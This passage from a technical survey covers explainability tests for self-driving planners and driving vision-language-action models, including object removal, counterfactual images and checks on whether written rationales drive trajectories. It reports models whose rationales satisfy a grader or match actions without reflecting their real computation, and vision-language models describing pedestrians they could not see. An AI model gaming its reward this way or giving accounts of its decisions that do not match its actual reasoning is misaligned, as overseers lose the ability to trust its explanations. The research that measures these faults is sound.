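|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 m | 8 m | 9 m | – |
| Pedestrian removed | 6 m | 13 m | 21 m | 6 m |
| Litter bin removed | 5 m | 8.5 m | 10 m | 0.5 m |

The effect is 6 − 0.5 = 5.5 metres. The formula ignores direction, so the engineer also has to check that the car sped up. Using several controls is safer, because a single litter bin gives a poor estimate of how much irrelevant edits move the plan. NVIDIA's shift test on PilotNet made a similar comparison by moving the salient pixels and the background separately.

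Changing an object can reveal more than removing it. If the planner releases the brake when a red light is turned green, but not when the light is moved slightly, it is probably responding to the colour.

### Finding the road user that made a driver stop

In *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, Li, Chan and Chen (2020) used object removal to work out which road user had made a human driver stop. Their network doesn't plan a path. It classifies about one second of video as "Go" or "Stop", where "Stop" includes giving way and steering around something. Software first tracks every vehicle and pedestrian. The method then masks one of them in every frame, deletes it from the list of tracked objects and runs the network again. The chosen object is

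k* = argmaxₖ s_Go(x₋ₖ)

where s_Go is the network's confidence in "Go". If the score is 0.1 for the full scene, 0.15 without the cyclist and 0.8 without the pedestrian, the method picks the pedestrian.

The researchers tested this on Honda Research Institute recordings of everyday driving, in which annotators had marked the object responsible for each stop. They also reimplemented several rival methods. The scores below are accuracies in per cent, averaged over ten thresholds for how much the chosen box must overlap the annotators' box.

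| Method | Crossing vehicle | Crossing pedestrian | Parked vehicle | Congestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random object | 15.1 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Predicted human gaze | 16.8 | 8.9 | 10.0 | 21.3 |
| Attention over objects | 36.5 | 21.2 | 20.1 | 8.9 |
| Pixel attention, then masking | 41.9 | 21.5 | 34.6 | 62.7 |
| Object removal | 43.0 | 27.0 | 39.8 | 81.0 |

The two methods that mask objects and rerun the network did best. One of them, adapted from Kim and Canny's attention filter, came within 1.1 points of object removal for crossing vehicles. Predicted gaze was barely better than chance in three of the four situations, because it tended to cluster around the vanishing point.

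These scores measure how well a method finds the cause of the human driver's stop, which may not be the cause of the network's output. In one failure, the driver was about to turn right and stopped for a car, but the method picked a white pickup truck. Li, Chan and Chen think the network had misjudged where the driver was going. If so, the truck may have caused the network's "Stop", in which case the test marked a faithful explanation as an error.

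The researchers also trained the network on scenes edited this way. They removed a random object from "Go" scenes and kept the label, assuming the driver would have kept going without it. This raised accuracy from 24.7% to 39.8% for parked vehicles and from 34.4% to 43.0% for crossing vehicles. An engineer testing a finished planner can't retrain it this way without changing the system under test. *DROID*, an extended version of the study (2021), redesigned the driver model but kept the causal approach.

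### Deleting road users that people judged irrelevant

Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, tested whether a model's output stays the same when irrelevant road users are removed. They used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which represents each road user as a track of positions, so deleting one leaves no hole in an image to fill.

Five people labelled each scene, marking every road user that might have influenced the recording vehicle's driver. The researchers treated a road user as influential if at least one labeller marked it. Even by this generous standard, only 13% of road users were influential on average.

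The models in this study, MultiPath++, SceneTransformer and Wayformer, are motion forecasters, not planners. Each predicted the recording vehicle's path but never controlled a car. The researchers scored the best of six predictions by minADE.

Deleting irrelevant road users improved the forecast in 43% of scenes, so an ordinary average would hide much of the effect. If the error rises by 0.2 metres in one scene and falls by 0.2 metres in another, the average change is zero. Roelofs and colleagues therefore averaged the size of the change and ignored its sign:

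Abs(Δ) = (1/n) Σᵢ |minADEᵢ(after) − minADEᵢ(before)|

| Deleted from the scene | Average absolute change in minADE |
|---|---|
| All influential road users | 0.145 m |
| All irrelevant road users | 0.131 m |
| As many irrelevant road users as there were influential ones | 0.051 m |
| All stationary road users | 0.089 m |

Deleting every irrelevant road user changed the error almost as much as deleting the influential ones. For the three forecasters trained only on the recording vehicle, the change was 26% to 38% of the original error. In most scenes the error changed by 0.1 metres or less, but in a few it changed by more than a metre, up to 8 metres.

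In a control test, the researchers deleted the same number of road users each time. Deleting those that people considered important had nearly three times the effect of deleting irrelevant ones. Much of the forecasters' sensitivity to irrelevant road users therefore came from deleting so many at once.

It is less clear why the irrelevant road users affected the forecasts at all. As in Jeon and colleagues' vehicle-removal test, the forecasters may have used other vehicles as a guide to the road, or nearly empty scenes may have been unfamiliar. In some examples, the forecast for the edited scene broke the rules of the road map, although the map was still in the input. Randomly deleting stationary road users during training reduced one forecaster's average change from 0.226 to 0.183 metres, but this could have discouraged it from using other vehicles as a guide or made emptier scenes familiar.

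The labels are also imperfect. In a queue of five cars, labelers were instructed to mark only the car directly ahead, even though braking by the first car could affect everyone behind it. A forecaster that reacted to the first car would therefore appear faulty.

minADE is also an indirect measure, because it compares each forecast with the recording and not with the forecast before the edit. A forecast that moves from one metre left of the true path to one metre right of it has the same error as before. Roelofs and colleagues therefore also measured how much the areas covered by the old and new paths overlapped, and found the same broad pattern.

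### Two causes that are each enough

Removing one object at a time can miss a cause. Suppose a car is approaching a crossing with a red light and a pedestrian in the road. The table shows how hard three imaginary planners would brake, in metres per second squared.

| Scene | Brakes for either | Brakes only for the light | Adds the two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light, pedestrian | 4 | 4 | 4 |
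| Red light, no pedestrian | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Green light, pedestrian | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Green light, no pedestrian | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A planner that brakes for either a red light or a pedestrian keeps braking just as hard until both are gone. If the engineer removes only the pedestrian, this planner behaves exactly like one that ignores pedestrians and would drive into one at a green light. To tell the two planners apart, the engineer also has to turn the light green and leave the pedestrian in the scene.

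Let B be the braking with both causes, B_L with only the red light, B_P with only the pedestrian and B₀ with neither. The interaction between the two causes is

I = B − B_L − B_P + B₀

It is 4 − 4 − 4 + 0 = −4 for the planner that brakes for either, and zero for the other two. A negative value means the causes overlap, so testing them separately understates their effect.

Reporting all four scenes is clearer than averaging each cause's effect over both orders of removal, as Shapley values do, because planners that combine the causes differently can have the same averages. For the planner that brakes for either cause, removing the pedestrian has an effect of 0 if the engineer does it first and 4 if the light is already green, for an average of 2. The planner that adds the causes together also has an average of 2 for each.

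An earlier method by Refaat and colleagues scored each road user by comparing a planner's output with and without it. Roelofs and colleagues point out that this can miss road users that matter, because if two pedestrians block the road, removing only one has no effect. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez's tests of PlanT 2.0 have the same problem, since two objects that masked each other's effect would both have counted as irrelevant.

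With 20 objects there are 190 pairs and more than a million combinations, so engineers can't test them all. They can start by removing a group of plausible causes. If the plan changes, they can put the objects back one at a time to find which of them is enough to make the car brake.

### Searching for the smallest change that flips a decision

A counterfactual explanation starts from a different decision, such as "move forward" in place of "stop", and searches for a small change to the image that would produce it. Unlike removing an object from the scene, this doesn't require someone to choose the object to test beforehand.

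A search over individual pixels usually finds an adversarial example, which changes the decision through alterations too slight for people to notice. Browne and Swift (2020) point out in *Semantics and explanation* that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent. They differ in whether the change means anything to people.

*STEEX*, by Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues (2022), addresses this by searching the latent space of a generator, a network that turns a short code z into a realistic image. The search looks for the code that minimises

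L_decision(M(G(z)), y) + λ L_dist(z, z_q)

Here G is the generator, M is the network being explained, y is the desired decision and z_q is the code for the original image. The first term is small when M makes the desired decision, and the second is small when the new code is close to the original. λ sets the balance between them.

STEEX keeps the outline of every region in place, so it can change the colour of a light but can't move a car. It gives each type of region, such as cars or traffic lights, its own part of the code, so a user can restrict the search to one type.

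Jacob and colleagues applied the method to a network that classifies whether the car can move forward. In one scene, the unrestricted search turned the traffic light green and switched off the brake lights of the car ahead, so it was unclear whether both changes were necessary. When they restricted the search to the traffic light, the decision still flipped to "move forward", although a stopped car was blocking the way.

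This scene contained two good reasons not to move, so changing only one of them should not have changed the output. A changed output is much more informative here than an unchanged one, because it points to a possible fault. Green or red gleams on buildings could also flip the decision, which is another possible fault.

*OCTET*, by Zemni, Chen and colleagues (2023), can also move, add and remove objects. Its generator builds a street scene from 40 "blobs", which learn to represent things such as a car or a stretch of road without any labels. Each blob k has five numbers φₖ for its position, size, shape and rotation, and a vector ψₖ for its appearance. The distance from the original is

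L_dist = Σₖ (‖φₖ − φₖ^q‖₁ + ‖ψₖ − ψₖ^q‖₁)

where ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute differences. This helps to keep the number of changes small. Moving one car by 4 units costs 4, the same as moving four cars by 1 unit each. With squared differences, as in STEEX, the single move would cost 16 and the four small moves only 4, so the search would tend to spread its changes over the scene.

In one example, the car ahead seemed to have its brake lights on, but the network did not choose "stop". OCTET found that the network would have chosen "stop" if that car had been closer with brighter brake lights, or if another vehicle had also shown brake lights. The second result surprised the researchers, who suggest investigating it.

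Both methods explained classifiers of permitted actions rather than planners. The same search could work on a planner if the desired decision were, say, a planned speed below 1 m/s. Zemni and colleagues similarly redefined the desired decision when they used OCTET to explain a network that marks drivable road.

When a search finds an altered image that changes the network's decision, the change people notice may not be responsible, because the search may also have made a faint change elsewhere. Engineers can check by making the visible change separately, with a tool that has no access to the network, and applying it to other scenes.

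Zablocki (2025), in *Explaining vision-based driving models*, describes GIFT, a method that derives general explanations from counterfactual images. One model describes how each counterfactual image differs from its original, and another uses many of these descriptions to propose explanations. For the decision "cannot turn right", the proposed causes included dense traffic in the left lane, a wet road and a bright dashboard. GIFT then edits images to add or remove each proposed cause and measures how often the decision changes. Zablocki rates both counterfactual and GIFT explanations as faithful, but the GIFT explanations get most of their support from this last step.

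### What OCTET's user study found

Zemni and colleagues tested whether counterfactual images help people understand a network with a known fault. They trained a classifier to predict whether the car could turn right, and deliberately taught it to respond to cars on either side of the road, even though cars on the left should have been irrelevant.

Forty volunteers familiar with deep learning took part, in two groups of 20. Both groups studied 16 images with the classifier's decisions, but only one group also saw OCTET's counterfactual images. Both groups then predicted the classifier's decisions on 12 new images without any explanations. The researchers chose these images to include six that the classifier got wrong, so a person who judged the road correctly every time would score 50%.

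The group with counterfactuals predicted 70% of the decisions correctly, compared with 52.5% for the control group (p = 0.0028). In written answers, 65% of the counterfactual group and none of the control group mentioned the left side.

This is good evidence that people learned something true about the classifier from the images, since they had to predict its mistakes as well as its correct decisions. However, the control group received no explanations, so the study doesn't show whether counterfactuals work better than saliency maps or a few well-chosen examples. About a third of the people who saw the counterfactuals still failed to mention the planted fault.

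Zablocki reports that detection rose to 100% with GIFT's text explanations. This is less impressive than it sounds, because an explanation that mentions traffic in the left lane gives people the answer.

### Artefacts and impossible scenes

A blurred patch where a pedestrian used to be might look like an obstacle, as the grey patches in occlusion tests might. A shadow left on the road might also keep the planner braking, so it must be removed along with the pedestrian. A control edit made elsewhere in the scene with the same tool leaves a similar blurred patch, which can help show whether the blur itself affects the planner.

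Li, Chan and Chen found an artefact of this kind in a scene with a group of pedestrians. Their method gave every pedestrian a high score, as if removing any one of them would let the car go, although several were each enough to make it stop. They suspected that masking one person also weakened the features of the people nearby. When they painted each pedestrian out of the image and ran the network without its masking mechanism, the scores fell.

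A generator also has to reproduce the original scene before editing it, and the reproduction alone can change the classifier's decision. Zemni and colleagues report that OCTET's reproductions kept the decision in 91.3% of images. Engineers should therefore compare the edited image with the unedited reproduction, and discard scenes in which the reproduction alone changes the output.

Researchers often check realism with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images using features from an image-recognition network. On driving scenes, STEEX scored 58.8 and an earlier method 141.6, where lower is better. But because FID compares whole sets, it doesn't test whether a particular scene could happen. A set of sharp, realistic pictures could still include a car facing the wrong way or a shadow with nothing to cast it.

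Holding everything else fixed can produce an odd scene. If a van has stopped for a pedestrian and an engineer removes only the pedestrian, the van is stopped for no reason. Letting the van drive on would be more natural, but the engineer would then be measuring the pedestrian's total effect, including the effect through the van. Engineers need to decide which effect they want to measure before they edit the scene.

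The car's history causes a similar difficulty. A recorded car has usually begun to slow down by the time it is close to a pedestrian. A planner with the inertia problem might keep braking after the edit removes the pedestrian, because the recorded speed is still falling. The edit should therefore begin before the driver first reacted, but the recorded speeds will still show the reaction unless the planner controls the car.

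### Closed-loop tests in edited scenes

Open-loop tests also miss the later effects of a change. Removing a parked van might move the first plan by only 20 centimetres, but the car could then reach the next junction sooner and meet a cyclist it would not otherwise have met. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) makes the related criticism that scores approximating closed-loop driving from open-loop tests lack counterfactual reasoning about safety-critical scenarios.

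Recent methods allow closed-loop edits to reconstructions of real drives. Many use Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a large number of small, soft-edged coloured blobs in three dimensions. Each vehicle has its own cluster of blobs, so software can move or delete that vehicle and then render the scene from wherever the self-driving car goes.

*Real2Sim* (2026) demonstrates this by moving a car into another lane, rotating one by 15 degrees, and placing a copy of it two car-lengths further ahead. It argues that reusing vehicles from the recording is more realistic than inserting models from a library, and illustrates the edits with pictures. *DecoupleGS* (2026), which is intended for closed-loop tests of end-to-end driving, aligns edited vehicles with the ground and adjusts their lighting to match the scene. These steps address floating cars and mismatched light, but a picture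 that looks right to a person may still contain traces that a network responds to, since NVIDIA's networks learned to steer by distortions too subtle for people to see.

*SIMSplat* (2025) edits vehicles and pedestrians in response to commands such as "remove all crossing pedestrians". It also adjusts the paths of surrounding road users so that they interact plausibly with the edited scene. These adjustments make the scene more natural, but a test built this way measures their effect together with that of the requested edit. The main score is the share of commands *SIMSplat* carries out successfully, which doesn't show that a planner would respond to the edited scene as it would to a real one.

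Other researchers use world models, networks that generate future observations from past ones and often from the car's actions. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) notes that many of these models are said to make counterfactual predictions, and that the evidence presented for two of them, Vista and Drive-WM, includes videos of unusual manoeuvres. *DriveFoundry* (2026) similarly shows what its model generates when the car's path is mirrored or its speed scaled. These examples change the car's own motion, so they don't test whether a model can correctly remove a pedestrian.

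*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) uses a world model to build closed-loop scenarios from recorded scenes, and reports that training in them substantially reduced a driving policy's collision rate. The test scenarios came from separate recordings, but testing was also in closed-loop simulation. If the same world model generated both sets, the policy may have partly adapted to the model's errors, such as other drivers who give way too readily.

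*BranchDrive* (2026) offers a stricter check of a world model's predictions. It runs different actions directly in the CARLA simulator and records the outcomes, so researchers can compare the predictions with those outcomes rather than with another generative model's output. This can expose a wrong prediction even when the video looks convincing, but only in traffic as CARLA simulates it.

Engineers could run a similar check on camera-based planners using real recordings. They could film a junction with and without a parked van, edit the van out of the first recording, and compare the planner's output on the edited recording with its output on the one filmed without the van. If the plans match across many pairs, similar edits are probably safe to use on hazards that nobody can stage.

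## How driving models produce natural-language rationales

Editing a scene can show what a plan depended on, but someone has to choose the edit, make it cleanly and run the network again. A driving VLA produces a rationale that anyone can read each time it plans. Teaching a model to do this is difficult because training needs examples of reasons, and nobody knows a network's real reasons well enough to write them down. Developers have instead used recordings of human driving, with reasons added by people and, more recently, by other language models.

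### From BDD-X to driving VLAs

*Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) introduced BDD-X, an early dataset of such reasons. Online workers who knew US driving rules watched dashcam videos and imagined that they were driving instructors. They filled in two boxes, one for what the driver did ("The car slows down") and one for why ("because it is about to merge with the busy highway"). The dataset covers 77 hours of driving in 6,984 videos, with more than 26,000 labelled actions.

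None of the workers who labelled BDD-X had driven the cars, so they inferred the drivers' reasons from the video. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the labels post-hoc rationalisations. A text generator trained on BDD-X learns what an observer would write about a human driver, which may have little to do with what a network computes from the same images.

Kim and colleagues tried to narrow this gap with attention. Their controller predicts acceleration and changes of course, weighting image regions much as Kim and Canny's network does. A second network takes the controller's outputs and generates the description and the reason. One version of this text generator reuses the controller's weighted image features. Another has its own attention map and is trained with a KL-divergence penalty for differing from the controller's map. A third has its own map without this penalty.

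Human judges rated each version's reasons for 250 video clips. They accepted 165 (66.0%) from the version with the penalty, 160 (64.0%) from the version with no link and 156 (62.4%) from the version with shared features. These differences are too small to rank the versions, and the ratings measure only how well the reasons suited the videos.

Later datasets go beyond single-sentence rationales. Kuznietsov and colleagues describe BDD-OIA, which takes complicated scenes from BDD-X and labels the objects that influenced the decision. DriveLM adds questions and answers to nuScenes scenes and links them in a graph, from what is in the scene, to what the other road users will do, to what the car should do.

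Developers also began to use language models to control the car as well as comment on its driving. Wayve's LINGO-1 (2023) explained driving but didn't control the car, while LINGO-2 (2024) generated both text and a trajectory. Waymo's EMMA (2024) uses one multimodal language model to interpret the scene and plan, and writes the car's future positions as text. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts 130 methods that put some form of reasoning between observation and action. Language is still the most common form, although a growing number of methods use predicted images or internal vectors.

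### How the words can reach the trajectory

Whether a rationale can influence the driving depends on what information reaches the part of the model that produces the trajectory. Let x be the camera images and other inputs, c the rationale, and a the trajectory.

Some models produce the text and the trajectory in parallel, so the trajectory follows p(a | x) and doesn't depend on the rationale c. Kim and colleagues' system works this way because they trained the controller first and froze it before training the text generator. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) reports that OmniDrive, a current example, has a planning head that doesn't take the rationale as input. Changing "stop" to "continue" in such a model's rationale can't affect the trajectory. If the text and the plan share layers,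 learning to write may still have changed how the model drives, but that influence ended with training.

AutoVLA generates its text first and then a series of action tokens, each of which stands for a small movement of the car. Every action token is conditioned on the text, so the trajectory a follows p(a | x, c), where x is the input, including the images, and c is the text. Any word in the text can therefore change the trajectory, but the trajectory might not depend on the text at all, because the model can also predict it from the images.

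ORION passes its planner the embedding h of a special planning token instead of the text of the rationale. The language model computes h from both the input x and the text c, and the trajectory a follows p(a | h). The text can therefore affect the plan only by changing h, which can also carry information that isn't in the text. For example, the rationale might mention a pedestrian while h mostly encodes the speed of the car ahead.

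Tang and colleagues point out another reason why words and trajectories may correspond only loosely. The words "bin" and "stalled car" have little in common, but a vehicle has to steer round both objects in the same way. Conversely, "nudge left" and "nudge right" differ by one word but lead to opposite manoeuvres. Manalu and colleagues edited rationales in AutoVLA, ORION and two Alpamayo models and found that their link to the trajectory was often weak.

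### How NVIDIA made its chain-of-causation labels

*Alpamayo-R1* criticises the labels in earlier rationale datasets. Some are vague, such as advice to be cautious. Some cite things that didn't affect the driving, such as sunny weather. Others refer to events that hadn't happened yet, because the annotators saw the whole clip. NVIDIA designed its "chain of causation" labels to avoid these faults.

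Labelling starts with a moment when the driver made a decision, usually half a second before the car began to brake or move sideways. Annotators first watch only the two seconds before that moment and list whatever might matter, such as a red light or a cyclist. They then watch the next six seconds to see what the driver did, and choose at most one decision about speed from a list of seven and one about lateral movement from a list of eight. Finally, they write a short rationale that links the decision to causes from their list.

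People label roughly a tenth of the 700,000 video segments this way, and vision-language models such as GPT-5 label the rest with a similar procedure. When GPT-5 judged the labels, the structured ones scored 132.8% higher on cause and effect than free-form ones. GPT-5 may favour the style of labels written by its own family of models, but its judgments matched those of human reviewers 92% of the time.

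These labels are more careful than those in BDD-X, but they still record an observer's view of why a human driver acted. The rules also specify which cause annotators should name. If the car is second in a queue at a red light, they should cite the stopped vehicle, not the light. A model trained on these labels will probably name the vehicle in such scenes, even if its own braking depended on the light.

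### How Alpamayo-R1 turns the rationale into a trajectory

Alpamayo-R1's decoder turns random numbers into a trajectory by a method called flow matching. During training, NVIDIA mixes a recorded value a, such as an acceleration, with random noise ε:

aₜ = t·a + (1 − t)·ε

The decoder learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise ε to the recorded acceleration a. If the driver braked at 2 m/s², then a = −2. With noise ε = 1, the direction is −3, and ten steps of 0.1 × (−3) bring the value from 1 to −2.

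On the road there is no recorded value, so the decoder must predict the direction from the noisy value and the language model's stored vectors, which represent the images, the car's recent motion and the rationale. The rationale "stop for the pedestrian" could turn the prediction towards braking, but so could the image vectors.

The language model learns to drive by writing each trajectory as 128 tokens after the rationale. These tokens make reinforcement learning easier, according to *Alpamayo-R1*. NVIDIA doesn't use them when the car drives. The decoder steers the car instead, and its errors don't adjust the language model's weights. If the reinforcement learning rewards agreement between the rationale and the trajectory tokens, that agreement still has to carry over to the decoder.

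### Rewarding text that agrees with the action

NVIDIA found that when a model was trained only to imitate the labels, its rationales sometimes contained invented causes or contradicted the motion it planned. In one case the rationale described stopping and then setting off again, but in the planned trajectory the car stopped halfway and stayed there. NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to try to correct this. The model produces several outputs for the same scene, each output i gets a reward rᵢ, and training favours those with a positive advantage Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄, where r̄ is the group's average reward.

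The reward has three parts:

- A large reasoning model compares the rationale with the label and grades it from 0 to 5.
- A set of rules converts the trajectory into simple actions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and compares them with the behaviour described in the text. The reward is 1 if both speed and steering match, and 0 if they don't or if the rules can't interpret the text.
- A trajectory score penalises distance from the human driver's path, collisions and jerky movement.

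NVIDIA tested combinations of these rewards on a small model with 0.5 billion parameters. The results describe the most likely of six outputs.

| Training | ADE | Rationale grade | Agreement of text and action | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Plus rationale reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Plus agreement reward | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
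| Plus safety reward | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

In the second row, rewarding the text alone raised its grade by 45%, but the text matched the car's behaviour less often than before. A developer who looked only at the grades would have thought the model's explanations had improved greatly. The grades are also somewhat circular, because the same critic supplied the reward and graded the result.

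Adding the agreement reward raised agreement between the rationale and the planned trajectory from 0.53 to 0.85, which is useful because a rationale that describes the wrong manoeuvre is a bad explanation. But the rules check only the manoeuvre, not the reason for it, so "stop for the red light" and "stop for the pedestrian" get the same reward if the car stops. The model can also get the reward by fitting the text to a trajectory it would have planned anyway, so higher agreement doesn't show that the rationale determines the trajectory.

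These results don't describe the released version of Alpamayo-R1, which is the one other researchers have tested. Manalu and colleagues report that this version had only supervised fine-tuning, and that reinforcement learning came with its successor, Alpamayo 1.5.

### What NVIDIA gained by adding rationales

NVIDIA fine-tuned the same 0.5-billion-parameter model in three ways to measure how rationales affect driving. The table gives the minADE over six seconds, in metres, when the models also received the route.

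| Output | Ordinary scenes | Difficult scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory only | 0.834 | 0.994 |
| Simple actions, then trajectory | 0.821 | 0.928 |
| Rationale, then trajectory | 0.794 | 0.868 |

NVIDIA's headline figure, an improvement of up to 12%, compares the top and bottom rows for difficult scenes. About half of that gain appeared when the model wrote only simple actions, without reasons. The other half appeared when it wrote full rationales, but this comparison can't isolate the cause. The words may have guided the trajectory, the extra labels may have taught the model more about driving, or generating the text may have given the network more computation before it planned.

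The closed-loop results come from 75 difficult 20-second scenarios in AlpaSim. The car left the road in 11% of them, down from 17%, with reported uncertainties of 2 and 3 percentage points respectively, so the improvement is probably real. The advertised 25% reduction in close encounters is a fall from 4% to 3%, well within the uncertainty. The average distance between incidents barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.87 km, when counting only encounters that were the car's fault.

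Writing rationales also takes time. The model needs 99 milliseconds per plan on a workstation graphics card, including 70 to write a 40-token rationale. The version that outputs only a trajectory needs 29 milliseconds. NVIDIA also drove a test car through city streets without human intervention, but the paper doesn't report the distance or number of trips.

### Rationales from a larger model

Alpamayo-R1 is now called Alpamayo 1. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1.5* (2026), released in March, can also answer users' questions and follow navigation instructions. In June, NVIDIA (2026) announced Alpamayo 2 Super, which combines a 32-billion-parameter language model with a 2-billion-parameter diffusion decoder.

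GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Alpamayo 2 Super AI model for safer robotaxis* describes Alpamayo 2 Super as a teacher from which developers can train smaller models that fit the vehicle's computer. The teacher itself is not mainly meant to run in a car. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* also suggests using the teacher's trajectories and rationales to evaluate the smaller models.

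This could be a good way to find mistakes, because a large model may detect a hazard that a small one missed. But as explanations of the small model, the rationales have the same weakness as those in BDD-X, because they come from an observer that didn't drive the car. The large model's statement that the car should slow for a cyclist doesn't show whether the network in the vehicle slowed for that reason.

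### Scoring a rationale

The oldest scores count the words a model's text shares with a human-written reference. BLEU counts matching runs of words, ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, and CIDEr gives more weight to unusual phrases. If the reference is "the car stops because the light is red", the sentence "the car stops because the light is green" matches seven of its eight words but gives an absurd reason. "It brakes for a red signal" gives the right reason but shares only the word "red".

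A model could score fairly well on BDD-X by learning the usual reason for each manoeuvre, without identifying the cause in the scene. For 165 clips in which two annotators had described the action identically, Kim and colleagues found a CIDEr score of 201 between the annotators' reasons. Replacing one of those reasons with one from a different video of the same action still gave a score of 137, about two-thirds as high.

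Question answering is easier to mark, especially with multiple choice. But Xie, Kong and colleagues found in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) that 78.6% of DriveLM's answers about the car's future movement were "going straight", so a model that always gives this answer looks competent. Alpamayo-R1's language model scored 66.2% on LingoQA, Wayve's set of driving questions, compared with 59.6% for GPT-4V. This suggests that Alpamayo-R1's model understands street scenes fairly well, but LingoQA doesn't involve planning a trajectory.

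In the newest approach, a language model grades the text. It can treat "brakes for a red signal" and "stops because the light is red" as equivalent, but its grades depend heavily on the information it is given. In one example from Xie and colleagues, an answer scored 86 out of 100 when the model had only a marking scheme and the correct answer. The score fell to 65 when they added the question, and to 60 when they added a description of the object.

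All these methods compare the text with what a person or another model considers the right answer, so Jacovi and Goldberg's objection applies to each of them. If a car with the inertia problem stays still at a red light because its speed reading is zero, any judge would give full marks to "waiting for the red light" and very few to the accurate rationale, "not moving because my speed reading is zero". A better judge would not help, because the score never uses the computation that produced the trajectory.

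### Plausible answers without images

A rationale can also fail earlier, by not describing what the cameras show. Xie and colleagues tested this with DriveBench, a set of questions adapted from DriveLM. They gave the questions to 12 vision-language models with normal images, images corrupted in 15 ways (such as fog, blur and lost frames), and completely black images. GPT-3.5 graded the answers from 0 to 100. The table shows results for three of the models. The one labeled "DriveLM" is a model fine-tuned on the DriveLM data.

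| Model and type of question | Normal images | Damaged images | Black images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, planning | 75.8 | 75.4 | 73.2 |
| DriveLM, planning | 68.7 | 67.6 | 65.2 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B, planning | 61.3 | 63.1 | 53.4 |
| GPT-4o, prediction | 51.3 | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| DriveLM, prediction | 44.3 | 39.7 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B, prediction | 49.4 | 43.5 | 5.6 |

GPT-4o's score for planning answers fell by less than 3 points when it could see nothing. General advice such as keeping a safe distance suits most scenes, and the questions often give clues by naming the camera and the object's position in the image. A model can guess from these clues that a car in the middle of the front view is going ahead.

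Some scores did fall without the images. DriveLM's and Qwen2-VL's scores collapsed on prediction questions, although there were only 61 of these. On multiple-choice questions about what objects were doing, Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 60% to 23.5%, while GPT-4o's barely changed, from 59% to 59.5%. The multiple-choice questions about the car's own behaviour are less informative. GPT-4o got only 25.5% of them right with normal images, about the same as random guessing among four options, so its score could not be expected to fall without them.

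The models gave some answers about degraded images that a safety driver would find believable. With water on the lens, most of the models listed traffic lights and pedestrians that weren't visible in the images. With motion blur, GPT-4o tended to answer that the car was driving fast.

The models could often detect that something was wrong, but their answers usually didn't mention it unless the question did. When Xie and colleagues worded the question to name the damage, several models began to answer that they couldn't determine what the object was doing, which lowered LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy by about 20 points. In a car, that answer would be safer than a lucky guess, but the benchmark counts it as an error.

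DriveBench is limited as evidence about driving VLAs because most of its models are general-purpose systems from 2024 or earlier, and they answered questions without planning a trajectory. Xie and colleagues also favoured questions that GPT-4o could interpret, which may have raised its score. But engineers can easily repeat the test on a current model by blacking out its cameras and checking whether its rationale still mentions things it could not have seen, such as a pedestrian.

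## Tests of whether rationales cause trajectories

Blacking out the cameras can expose a rationale that doesn't describe the scene. But a rationale can also describe the scene perfectly and have no effect on the driving. Several groups tested driving VLAs for this in 2025 and 2026. Their results seem to conflict, partly because they measured four different properties:

- **The text fits the scene.** The things it names are there and matter to the driving.
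- **The text fits the trajectory.** The manoeuvre it describes is the one the car plans.
- **The trajectory depends on the text.** Editing the text, with everything else fixed, changes the plan.
- **Both respond to the scene.** Editing the scene changes the text and the plan.

Each property can hold without the other three, as four imaginary cars at a red light show.

| Car | Rationale | Trajectory | Only property that holds |
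|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Stop for the red light" | Keeps its speed | Text fits the scene |
| B | "Keep speed, the light is green" | Keeps its speed | Text fits the trajectory |
| C | "Accelerate, the light is green" | Brakes | Trajectory depends on the text |
| D | "Turn left around the roadworks" | Brakes | Both respond to the scene |

Car A describes what its cameras show but plans from its speed reading alone. Car B writes the same sentence and drives the same way at every junction. Car C also writes the same sentence everywhere, but its planner has learned to brake whenever the word "accelerate" appears, so deleting that word would change the plan. Car D computes its text and its trajectory from the image, and neither depends on the other. When the light turns green, it speeds up and writes "turn right for the tram", although there is no tram.

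Car C is contrived, but a real model behaved rather like it in one of the tests.

### Five edits to the rationale

Manalu and colleagues tested dependence directly. They let each model write its rationale, edited the text, and had the model plan again with the same images, random seed and other inputs. They used five edits:

- *Delete* removes the text.
- *Filler* replaces it with dots and line breaks of the same length.
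- *Swap* inserts the decision sentence from another scene.
- *Mistake* has a language model rewrite the decision, so that "nudge left" might become "nudge right".
- *Negate* reverses the decision with a fixed template. A rationale for stopping becomes a statement that the path is clear.

A model might react to any change of wording, even one that keeps the meaning. The researchers therefore also paraphrased each rationale and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

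Δ = D(a_edit, a_own) − D(a_para, a_own)

Here a_own is the trajectory planned from the model's own text, a_edit and a_para are those planned from the edited and paraphrased texts, and D is the ADE between two trajectories. If a rewritten decision moves the plan by 0.8 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.2 metres, Δ is 0.6 metres. A negative Δ means the edit moved the plan less than the paraphrase did.

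For comparison, the researchers also blanked each model's cameras and measured how far the plan moved. The table shows average effects in metres, from 799 DriveLM scenes and 349 recorded events in NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset.

| Model and dataset | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate | Cameras blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
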